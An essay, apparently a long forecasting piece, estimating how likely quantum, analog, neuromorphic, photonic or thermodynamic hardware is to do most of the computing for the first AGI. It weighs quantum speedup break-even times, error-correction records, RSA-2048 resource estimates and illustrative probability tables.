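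| Speedup | Ten trillion steps a second | One H100 | A million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 22.5 hours | 94 days | 257,000 years |
| Cubic | 3 seconds | 27 seconds | 7.5 hours |
| Quartic | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |

Even this estimate is generous, because it treats six Toffoli gates as equal to one operation on an H100. If each step is a 10-bit multiplication that needs 200 gates in a row, each step takes 3 milliseconds. Against a million H100s, the cubic speedup then breaks even after 60 days and the quartic one after 72 minutes.

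The illustration also assumes one of the faster kinds of quantum computer. Basic operations on machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms are typically a hundred to a thousand times slower. If *t*_q is a hundred times longer, the quadratic break-even time is ten thousand times longer, so 22.5 hours becomes 26 years. Some neutral-atom designs make up part of the difference by needing fewer rounds of checks. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports rounds of 4.45 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on a superconducting machine, but estimates that the methods as a whole are only 10 to 20 times slower.

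Many recent advances reduce the number of qubits a computation needs, not the time it takes. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion machines, projects that 100 very reliable logical qubits would need about 30,000 physical ones, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, to about 100,000, but Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues note that the calculation would take nearly a month. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) also accepts a slower computation in exchange for fewer qubits. In its smallest design for RSA-2048, looking up stored numbers takes about 71 basic operations per Toffoli gate, compared with 7 in a larger design. These reductions could bring useful quantum computers sooner, but they don't help a quadratic speedup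 break even.

Price makes the comparison worse for quantum computers. Hoefler and Troyer suggest they would be worth using for chemistry and codebreaking at $1,000 an hour. A machine with a million physical qubits could reach that price only if it cost no more than about $20 per qubit, including the electronics. At that hourly price and their assumed 10 microseconds per logical step, a million steps would cost about $2.80. If an H100 rents for a round $2 an hour, the same money buys about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

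Bitcoin mining is a good test case for this because miners search blindly for a number that passes a fixed check, and Grover's algorithm speeds up that kind of search. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues calculate that even if a quantum computer could run the check in one microsecond, an assumption they call "fantastical", it would do the equivalent of 0.25 trillion checks a second, while one popular mining machine does 110 trillion. Under realistic assumptions, the quantum figure is more than ten orders of magnitude lower still. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) also finds that digital mining is faster and costs less.

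### What would overturn the argument

Much faster gates could make quadratic speedups useful. In the simulated annealing example, Babbush and colleagues compared the quantum computer with a digital one a thousand times faster than a single core. They found that gates ten times faster would cut the break-even time from 880 years to 8.8 years, gates a hundred times faster to 32 days, and gates a thousand times faster to 7.7 hours. The 15-microsecond gate already provides the first tenfold improvement.

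McArdle and colleagues describe several ways to speed up the machine further. If distant qubits can interact, a logical operation may need only a few rounds of checks instead of 25 or more, though decoding becomes harder. A related design that rearranges logical qubits quickly has cut estimated running times by a factor of 10 to 100 for some problems in codebreaking and chemistry. But where each gate depends on the result of the last, extra qubits can't make the machine faster than its reaction time. Cutting that time from 15 microseconds to 1 would require faster measurements and decoders. At 1 microsecond, with six gates per step, an algorithm with a quadratic speedup would break even with one H100 after 10 hours, but with a thousand H100s only after more than a year.

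Better speedups would matter more than faster gates. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still assume that a practical advantage will probably require more than a quadratic speedup. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* lists their examples of problems with good evidence of such a speedup, including factoring, simulating molecules and some kinds of optimisation. It has no entry for training or running neural networks, though the list isn't meant to be complete. The closest entries are finding a hidden pattern in noisy data and solving linear equations, and the latter has the loading and readout problems described earlier.

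For some of the listed problems, error correction is a minor obstacle. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) studies how chains of interacting quantum particles change over time. The computation a digital computer needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so the quantum computer overtakes it at about 15 to 34 sites, depending on the accuracy required and the quantum hardware's error rate.

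*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) covers a task closer to AI, drawing random samples from a model in which every variable affects every other. Certain machine-learning methods also need this kind of sampling. Earlier quantum algorithms copied a digital method and sped it up quadratically. The new algorithm also uses a quantum process to propose each new sample, and its total speedup is about sixth-degree. On the same assumed hardware, the break-even time falls from about 1,000 years to less than a day. However, Incudini and Mazzola extrapolated the speedup from measurements on models with only 3 to 10 variables, and today's language models don't depend on this kind of sampling.

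Even an exponential speedup can disappear when it applies to only part of the work. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, examined a proposal to turn many steps of neural network training into one enormous system of linear equations and solve it with HHL. They assumed that each resource-intensive gate took just 10 nanoseconds and that the digital computer used for comparison did only a billion operations a second, about a millionth of an H100's speed.

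The equation solver on its own broke even on a network with about 1,000 weights, but the run would take some 30 years. Reading out just 100 weights accurately would then mean repeating the calculation about ten billion times. The full method broke even with ordinary training only at about 10²¹ weights, more than two billion times as many as the largest Llama 3 model has, and would take more than 10²⁰ seconds, hundreds of times the age of the universe. Wolf and colleagues based their estimate on an older version of the solver because nobody had published a full estimate for the faster one, so the true figures may be lower. But a digital computer must first calculate how the error depends on every weight, so the exponential speedup can't apply to the whole job.

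The illustrative forecaster gave a 20% chance that somebody will find a better than quadratic speedup for most of AI's work. A quartic speedup would probably survive error correction even against a large data centre, a cubic one might not, and one only slightly better than quadratic almost certainly wouldn't. If somebody does find a better than quadratic speedup, the forecaster might give a 50% chance that the algorithm would still beat digital chips in practice.

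## Whether the quantum machine would arrive in time

The third reason for giving quantum computers a low probability is that they may not be ready in time. Even a quantum algorithm better than any that digital chips can run can't help produce the first AGI until somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to run it. Today's quantum computers are far too small, and AGI may be only a few years away.

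### Where the machines stand

In October 2026 Quantinuum announced the lowest error rate anyone had measured in a logical qubit. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which stored a logical qubit on Helios, a machine with 98 trapped ions, ran 20 rounds of error checks and read the qubit out. In the largest version, 37 ions held the data and 36 helped with the checks. Of 29,000 runs, 3 failed, or about five errors per million rounds, though with so few failures the plausible range is roughly three to nine. Google's superconducting Willow chip made about 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*.

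The trend in error rates matters more than the record. Each increase in size, from 7 data ions to 19 and then to 37, cut the error rate about twelvefold. Breaking encryption takes an error rate of around one in a trillion, so six or seven more increases would be enough if each one helped as much. They would bring this error-correcting code to about 270 to 330 data ions per logical qubit, but nobody has tested whether the twelvefold gains continue at such sizes. That range fits Quantinuum's projection of 30,000 ions for 100 logical qubits, if the logical qubits can share a small pool of ions for error checks. Quantinuum estimates that a competing superconducting machine would need about 900,000 physical qubits.

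Storing a logical qubit is also easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues measured about seven errors per 100,000 operations on pairs of logical qubits. These were easy operations, which don't need magic states, and Helios was too small to try them with the largest version of the code. According to The Vanguard USA, Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who wasn't involved, called the result impressive but told New Scientist that error rates might not stay as low in more complex operations.

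IBM and the University of Chicago have used many more logical qubits, with less protection for each. In July 2026 they ran a benchmark with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, according to IBM (2026). (T gates, like Toffoli gates, usually need magic states.) The run took about 15 minutes, and the team estimated that leading digital methods would take infeasibly long. The logical error rate was ten times lower than the physical one, a large improvement but still far above one in a trillion.

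Quantinuum expects to have Apollo, a fully error-corrected machine, by 2029. QuEra (2026), which builds computers from neutral atoms, plans to have Libra in 2028, with more than 256 logical qubits and about a million reliable operations. A later announcement by QuEra (2026) describes a successor with more than 1,000 logical qubits and a billion reliable operations, due in 2028 or 2029. The US Department of Energy has invited proposals for machines with at least 100 logical qubits, which would have to perform about 230 times as many hard operations as current experiments, according to FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD to launch quantum error correction*.

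Company roadmaps are partly advertising, and even the billion operations that QuEra promises are at the low end of what quantum computers need for wide use. Caltech physicist John Preskill estimated in a December 2025 talk, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers), that wide use will require billions or trillions of two-qubit operations. Machines without error correction can perform thousands.

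### How large is large enough

Nobody knows how large a quantum computer would have to be to run AGI, because nobody has the algorithm. Most forecasts are instead about a machine that can break RSA-2048 encryption, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

Such a machine is a reasonable stand-in for the smallest one that could matter to AI. If somebody found a quartic speedup for all 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training, the quantum computer would need about 5 million steps. At 200 Toffoli gates a step, that is about a billion gates, close to the number in the latest design for breaking RSA-2048. With a cubic speedup, it would need about 160 billion gates. Neither figure includes loading the data or storing the network's weights, which might take a much larger machine.

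Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) put it at 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut this more than twentyfold with the same assumed error rate and layout, though the calculation takes longer. In 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* brought the number below 100,000 with codes that pack logical qubits more tightly. A newer version needs about 72,000 qubits and 3.7 days, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

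These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. In March 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* gave the lowest estimate so far. Two months later, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* estimated fifty times as many for a machine that also uses neutral atoms but links six processors and a memory. Depending on how long its users will wait, the Pinnacle design needs between 179,000 and 30 million qubits on a machine that takes 100 microseconds per round of checks and makes one error in a thousand operations.

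The number of gates is also falling. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts it by up to 78.6% from Gidney's 2025 design. The circuits with the fewest Toffoli gates use more logical qubits than Gidney's, and they need nearly ninety easy two-qubit operations for each Toffoli. Li and colleagues have not yet worked out how long these circuits would take on a physical machine.

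### AI and quantum engineering

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the main improvements in Li and colleagues' design. A month earlier, researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra had given Claude Mythos 5 plain-language descriptions of eight quantum computing tasks. Claude wrote each circuit as a program, another program checked it and scored the resources it used, and Claude tried again. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude found circuits with fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The product of qubits and gates fell by factors of 4.1 to more than 9,100.

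One of the largest improvements was for a step in breaking elliptic-curve encryption, where Claude's circuit used 17 times fewer gates and 12% more qubits than the smallest earlier design. But Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other designs already used fewer gates by using many more qubits. Nobody has run any of the new circuits on a quantum computer.

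Still, better circuits bring useful quantum computers closer. Between 2017 and 2025, work by many research groups cut the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco, a cluster of atoms that helps bacteria make fertiliser, from about 50 trillion to 340 million. If AI can make improvements like that in weeks, a quantum computer could become useful years earlier, even if engineers add qubits no faster.

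AI is also helping researchers improve quantum computers. Mikhail Lukin's group at Harvard built a neural network decoder that cut error rates by up to 17 times compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026). At QuEra, four specialists spent about three weeks writing a program to recover from laser faults, but it handled only the faults they had foreseen. BitMat's *QuEra automatizza con Anthropic un sistema laser per computer quantistici* reports that Claude then worked through hundreds of faults on a test bench and wrote a program that restores the lasers in seconds. QuEra's engineers set the limits of the experiment and decided what counted as success, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*.

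The date of a large quantum computer therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, and so does the date of AGI.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extended the trends in record qubit counts and error rates for superconducting machines. They combined the two into a score, which estimates how many almost perfect logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code:

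score = *N* × [4 × log(√10 × *p*/10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻²/*p*) + 1]⁻²

Here *N* is the number of physical qubits and *p* is the error rate of a two-qubit operation. For 100 qubits with an error rate of 0.1%, roughly the level of the best superconducting machines in late 2025, the expression in brackets equals 63, so the score is 100/63², or about 0.025.

The model gave a 90% chance that the score would reach 1 between early 2026 and early 2033, with a median of early 2030. A score of 1 requires almost 4,000 qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, so the forecast is still unresolved. If Willow's or Helios's logical qubit counts, under a looser standard, the milestone came early. For breaking RSA-2048, the model gave a range of 2039 to 2058, with a median of 2050.

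That second forecast now looks too late. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take a score of 4,100, or 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. Going from 100 qubits to 16 million takes about 17 doublings, but reaching the newer estimate of 72,000 takes between nine and ten. If qubit counts double at a steady pace and error rates stay the same, the lower estimate nearly halves the wait. Sevilla and Riedel called their hardware assumptions optimistic, and they may still be right about that, but they didn't foresee how much less hardware the task would need.

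The D-Wave user in the 2014 *Superintelligence* reading group was fairly certain that nothing like a 512-qubit fully entangled quantum computer would exist before 2034. The user also thought that all progress had stalled, which was certainly wrong. If the forecast was about physical qubits, it is close to failing, because researchers have already computed with arrays of hundreds of atoms. It was more likely about reliable qubits, since the user thought 512 would be enough to break basic RSA. IBM's 70 reliable qubits are still far short of that, but QuEra would prove the forecast wrong by 2029 if it met its plan.

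The Global Risk Institute's annual survey asks quantum experts how likely it is that a machine will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. The experts choose ranges, and the reports give a pessimistic and an optimistic average. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* gives the optimistic average for such a machine within ten years as 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) puts it at 34%, and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani) puts it at 49%. The pessimistic average rose from 19% to 28% between the last two surveys.

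Part of this rise is automatic, because each year's ten-year window ends a year later. In the 2025 survey, the optimistic chance goes from 49% at ten years to 70% at fifteen, or about four percentage points for each added year. The annual rises from 2022 to 2024 were no larger than that, so the experts had hardly changed their minds about the date. The 2025 rise was about 11 points more than the moving window explains, which suggests that the experts had begun to expect the machine sooner.

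Ivezic (2026), in a review also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, warns that only 26 experts answered, down from 37 in 2023. The middle option covers 30% to 70%, so a few people changing their answers can move the average a lot. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the ones that followed, so opinion has moved both ways. The experts in the latest survey answered before the Pinnacle and 10,000-atom designs came out.

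None of these code-breaking forecasts has reached its date, but so far they have mostly erred towards expecting the machine too late, in large part because algorithms and error-correcting codes have improved. That justifies moving the dates somewhat earlier, but not everyone has moved them far. In June 2026, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) still gave a code-breaking machine about a one-in-six chance of arriving by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050.

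### Working out the race

Most AGI forecasts made in late 2026 give much earlier dates. In October The Free Press Journal reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. According to Digg, Legg in November gave minimal AGI a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The two Metaculus medians, September 2027 and November 2030, are close to these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which used a much harder standard, is the outlier at 2050.

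The table gives illustrative dates for AGI and for a quantum computer big enough for AI work. The AGI column is conditional on AGI arriving by 2050, as in the question stated earlier. The last row of the quantum column includes "never". The fourth column is the chance that the quantum computer arrives in an earlier period, plus half the chance that it arrives in the same one.

| Period | AGI arrives | Quantum computer arrives | Chance it beats an AGI of that period | Contribution |
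|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2029–32 | 20% | 14% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2033–40 | 12% | 45% | 37.5% | 4.5% |
| After 2040 | 8% | 40% | 80% | 6.4% |

If AGI arrives in 2033–40, for example, the chance that the quantum computer comes first is 1% + 14% + half of 45%, or 37.5%. Multiplying by the 12% chance that AGI arrives in that period gives 4.5%. Adding the results for all the periods gives a total probability of 12.8%, or about 0.13.

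About 85% of that total comes from the two rows in which AGI arrives after 2032, although those rows have only a fifth of the probability for AGI. People who expect AGI late should therefore give quantum computing a higher probability, even if they agree with everyone else about quantum hardware. Someone certain that AGI will arrive between 2033 and 2040 would put the chance that the quantum computer comes first at 37.5%, while someone certain that it will arrive before 2029 would put it at 0.5%. A later date also leaves more time to find the missing algorithm. Some of the disagreement about quantum AGI may be about when AGI will arrive.

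The AGI dates in the table are earlier than those in previous sections, which were weighted 50% near 2030, 30% near 2040 and 20% near 2050. Those weights suit a more demanding definition of AGI. Using them in the last three rows raises the total to 31%.

The quantum dates are generous. They put the chance of the machine arriving by 2040 at 60%, about the middle of the range in the latest expert survey, but that survey was about breaking codes, and AI may need a larger machine. Changing the probabilities to 1%, 8%, 21% and 70%, to match *Quantum Horizon*'s 30% chance by 2040, lowers the total to about 9%.

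Counting ties as half is generous too. People would need time to write software for the new machine and train an AI on it, so a quantum computer that arrived a few months before AGI would probably play no part in producing it. If the quantum computer has to arrive at least one period earlier, the total is 6.8%.

### What the link between the dates does

The calculation treats the arrival dates of AGI and the quantum machine as independent, but they are linked because AI helps design quantum circuits and decoders. If AGI arrives late because AI has improved slowly, quantum engineers will have had less help, and their machine will probably be late too. Quantum computing has its best chance when AGI arrives late, so this link lowers its odds.

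Some quantum computers expected in the 2030s may also be built only because an AGI designed them, and any such machine can't have produced the first AGI. A forecast that includes these machines overstates how many quantum computers would have arrived without AGI.

The link could also help quantum computers arrive before AGI. AI might become extremely good at physics and engineering but lack some other ability that AGI needs, such as forming long-term memories. Quantum engineers would then have years of excellent help before AGI arrived. Or digital chips might stop improving, as Dettmers expected, which would delay AGI and send more money and talent into quantum computing.

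The next table shows how much this could matter. It changes the quantum dates in the cases where AGI arrives after 2032 and adjusts the other cases to keep the overall quantum dates the same.

| If AGI arrives after 2032 | Quantum by 2028 | 2029–32 | 2033–40 | After 2040 | Chance quantum is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 1% | 14% | 45% | 40% | 12.8% |
| Slow AI delays quantum computers | 1% | 6% | 33% | 60% | 10.5% |
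| AI short of AGI speeds them up | 1% | 22% | 57% | 20% | 15.1% |

The delay seems somewhat more likely than the speed-up, because the AI skills that help quantum engineers are largely the ones that bring AGI closer. But AI can already do useful quantum engineering, and engineers will keep that help even if progress towards AGI slows. A small reduction, from 13% to perhaps 11% or 12%, is reasonable. Moving the expected date of AGI by a few years changes the estimate much more.

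## The other candidates

Quantum computers need a new algorithm before they can do much of the computing for AI. Most of the other candidates don't, because they do the same multiplications as a GPU and are designed to use less energy. The illustrative estimates so far leave a 2% to 8% chance for all these candidates together, including mixtures in which no single kind of hardware does most of the computing.

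### Analog chips

An analog chip stores each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage for each input, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up in a shared wire. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 volts and conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.6 microamps. A converter then turns the current into a digital number. Because the weights stay in the devices, the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, which can take more energy than multiplying by them.

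*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) tested a chip from IBM and Micron that holds about 24 million weights in flash memory. The chip did the multiplications for an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, and software did the rest. On a test with ten categories of picture, the network got 95.96% right, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. With a hundred categories, it got 76.57% right, compared with 79.8%.

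The analog chip did 4.2 trillion operations per joule, with errors like those of a digital chip that stores each weight in three to four bits. An H100 at full speed does about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule by Nvidia's specifications, so the analog chip was about 1.5 times as efficient. The comparison is rough because the H100's figure is lowered by including its memory and raised by assuming full speed, which it rarely reaches.

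This chip's main advance is its density. At that density, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3 model would fit on the silicon area of about 100 H100s, compared with more than 7,000 at the density of an IBM analog chip from 2023.

Companies promise far better efficiency. EnCharge aims for 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts, according to *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026). TetraMem has finished designing a chip for small models, according to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026). Microchip's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026) gives the highest figure, which is for Mythic's next generation of chips.

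| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Weights on the chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, 2022 | 5.2 | 76 million | Published result |
| IBM, 2023 | 20 | 8.5 million | Published result |
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | 4.2 | 24 million | Published result |
| EnCharge EN100 | 24 | Not given | Target |
| TetraMem MLX300 | 50–80 | 64 million | Target |
| Mythic, next generation | 120 | Not given | Company claim |

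The chips work at different precisions, so small differences mean little. Mythic now promises 23 times the efficiency of its 2022 chip, but a forecaster should wait for measurements before believing it.

Large language models are harder to run on analog chips than small image networks are. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, on arrays of resistive memory. Its average score on a set of tests fell from 74.4% with ordinary arithmetic to 27.0% on the simulated arrays a day after the weights were loaded. This is partly because all the outputs of an array share one converter range. If the converter has 64 levels and one output is 60 times the usual size, the usual outputs all fall on the lowest one or two levels.

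Karfakis and Gupta's method spreads large values out before they reach the converter. For example, it would turn the outputs (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, −4), which has the same sum of squares but half the peak, and digital circuits would reverse the change afterwards. Together with related adjustments, this brought Phi-4 back to 72.2% without retraining. Attention, the step that compares tokens with each other, stays digital because both sets of numbers it uses are new each time and can't be stored in advance.

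Analog chips could probably run today's models, although the evidence for large models comes from simulation. They are less suited to training, which changes the weights at every step. Microchip rates the memory cells it supplies to Mythic for 100,000 rewrites, while Meta updated the weights of its largest Llama 3 model about a million times.

Investors are still interested. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 and wants to make chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient than today's, according to The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026). Its chips would compute with oscillators that influence each other. Inc. Russia reports that the company's image generator, Un-0, so far runs only on a software simulation of those chips.

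### Hinton's argument about copying

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in 2022 that each analog chip should learn its own weights. Training could then make use of each chip's quirks, and manufacturers could make chips cheaply because they wouldn't have to be identical. But weights learned on one chip wouldn't work on another, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton called this mortal computation. A new chip would have to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, a process called distillation.

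By 2023 Hinton had come to think this drawback might be decisive. Thousands of identical digital copies of a model can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, one exchange carries 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Hinton estimated that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits, so people would need about 160 billion sentences to share as much. He concluded that digital intelligence may be better than biological intelligence, even though it uses far more energy.

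One reply is that an analog chip doesn't have to learn. Engineers can train a model on digital chips, keep an exact file of the weights and load it onto any number of analog chips. Narayanan and colleagues did this with one chip. The copies will differ slightly, but Karfakis and Gupta's simulations suggest those differences need not matter much. EnCharge avoids even these differences. According to IEEE Spectrum, its chips keep the weights in digital memory, multiply with simple logic circuits and use capacitors only to hold and combine the results. A capacitor's value depends on its shape, which chip factories control very precisely.

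Distillation is also better than it sounds. A teacher model that gives a probability for every possible next word passes on much more information than one that gives only the most likely word. AI companies already use distillation to make smaller models. But the student model rarely matches the teacher exactly, and repeating the process for every new chip would be expensive.

Hinton's argument is therefore strong against training on analog chips but weak against running a finished model on them. It would matter more if AGI had to keep learning while it worked, as the memory requirement in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition implies. Analog copies would gradually diverge if the first AGI learned by changing its weights, but they need not if it saved its memories to a digital file.

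### Neuromorphic chips

Intel's Loihi 2 chip has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. A core sends a message only when there is data to pass on. In 2024, Intel connected 1,152 of these chips to make Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. A year later, Zhejiang University in China announced a machine with more than 2 billion.

Neither number says much about AI, because a language model's ability depends on its weights and how it was trained. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, tried an actual language model with 370 million weights. It wasn't an ordinary one. Every weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying, and a running memory replaces attention. These are their estimates for a text of 16,000 tokens and one user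 at a time:

| | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| H100, same model | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| Small Nvidia GPU, ordinary model of similar size | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 looks 24 times as efficient as the H100 at generating text, but that comparison gives the H100 only one user, which leaves it mostly idle. Data centres serve many users together, so the chip can fetch each weight once for all of them. If a hundred users shared the H100 and its power use stayed the same, each token would take 98 millijoules, a quarter of Loihi 2's figure. Loihi 2's advantage is more convincing for robots and phones, which usually serve one user. Abreu and colleagues also based the Loihi 2 figures on a preliminary version that put one block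 of the model on one chip.

The special model is another obstacle. It averaged 39.6% on a set of language tests, while an ordinary model of the same size averaged 41.1% and a somewhat larger, better-trained one averaged 51.1%. If 370 million weights fill the 32-chip system that Abreu and colleagues used, all of Hala Point could hold about 13 billion, a thirtieth as many as the largest Llama 3 model has.

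*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new kind of chip, possibly a neuromorphic one. His benchmark is the brain's 20 watts. That schedule ends between 2036 and 2041, but the latest illustrative dates give an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2032. Intel's existing neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2, computes by switching transistors between 0 and 1, so an AGI that ran on it would count as digital under the rules proposed earlier.

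### Photonic chips and Mazeika's forecast

A photonic chip can multiply by sending a beam of light through a modulator, which lets a set fraction of it through. A detector then adds up the light from many beams. The multiplication itself takes very little energy, but turning electrical signals into light and back takes a lot. A grid of *n* × *n* modulators does *n*² multiplications for about 2*n* conversions, so a larger grid uses less conversion energy per multiplication. A 256 × 256 grid does 128 multiplications per conversion, and a 1,000 × 1,000 grid does 500.

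The start-up Neurophos is designing a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of modulators. Jacobs explains in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that standard modulators are about two millimetres long, too big for a grid that size, and that Neurophos says its own are about 10,000 times smaller. The company projects 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on one to two kilowatts. Most of that power would go into the conversions, and mass production is several years away.

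Measured results are much more modest. In April 2025, researchers at Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that their photonic processor did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion per joule at full speed. But the photonic processor ran existing image and text networks, so photonic chips don't necessarily need new models.

Lightmatter isn't relying on that processor. *A New Kind of Computer* (Lightmatter, 2025) presents it as a look at what might come later and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. Lightmatter (2026) announced a product that supplies laser light for such connections.

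In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT demonstrated a photonic processor that worked with an AMD GPU to run a language model. The photonic processor performed Fourier transforms, which replaced one of the compute-heavy steps in attention. The Russian report *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) ("An AI model has been run on an optical processor") points out that Q.ANT gave no comparison of speed or energy use. Commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027, according to *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026).

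In 2022, many people would have expected more from photonic and analog hardware by now. The AI researcher Mantas Mazeika, one of the readers who urged Moreno to stay in quantum computing, thought such hardware would probably have "enormous impacts on capabilities", much like those of GPUs between 2012 and 2019. Mazeika expected quantum computing to come a little later. Moreno replied more cautiously in *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* that photonics might play a role, but that hardware was far from Moreno's own field.

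Almost five years later, photonic and analog chips have had nothing like the effect of GPUs. GPUs took over neural network training within a few years of 2012, but no leading model has moved to photonic or analog chips, and the largest network that Narayanan and colleagues put on their analog chip had 11 million weights. Light carries data between AI chips, but data centres already used optical cables in 2022. Mazeika gave no date, so the forecast hasn't failed, and the order still looks right, since photonic and analog chips can already run real networks. But anyone who accepted the forecast in 2022 should now expect the change to come later or be smaller.

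### Thermodynamic chips

A spring shows how heat can do a calculation. Random jostling moves a stiff spring less than a loose one, and doubling the stiffness halves the average squared movement. Measuring the movement therefore gives 1 divided by the stiffness. A network of linked springs does the same for a whole matrix. If *A* describes the stiffness of the springs and the links between them, then, in suitable units,

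average of *xᵢxⱼ* = entry (*i*, *j*) of *A*⁻¹

where *xᵢ* is the displacement of spring *i*. For two springs with *A* = (2, 1; 1, 2), the average squared displacement of each is 2/3 and the average product of the two is −1/3, which are the entries of the inverse matrix. The averages take time to settle. Measuring a squared displacement to within about 1% takes roughly 20,000 independent readings.

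Normal Computing, a company in New York, built an electrical version with eight linked circuits. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* explains that natural noise was too weak to drive it, so the team added artificial noise, which used extra energy. The team calculated that a much larger version would be faster than digital hardware and use less energy. Normal's newer chip, CN101, uses digital processing, and outside experts haven't yet assessed it. Tom's Hardware describes the company's plan to put such chips in servers beside ordinary processors and GPUs, so that each handles the problems it suits.

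Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory simulated a thermodynamic computer that turns random static into a picture. By a rough comparison, it would give off about 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network. In another simulation, which Molecular Foundry (2026) describes, thermodynamic neurons recognised 93% of handwritten digits. Digital networks have exceeded 99% on that test since the 1990s. Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that thermodynamic designs so far are only as capable as the small neural networks of around 1990.

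Extropic, which has a provisional agreement for US government funding, is closest to building a large machine. Its chips consist of p-bits, circuits that flicker between 0 and 1 with a probability the user can set. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduces the Z1 chip, which has 269,568 p-bits and draws under a watt. The company has finished the design and plans to give early users access in 2027, along with a cluster of a billion p-bits. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that already spans more than one chip.

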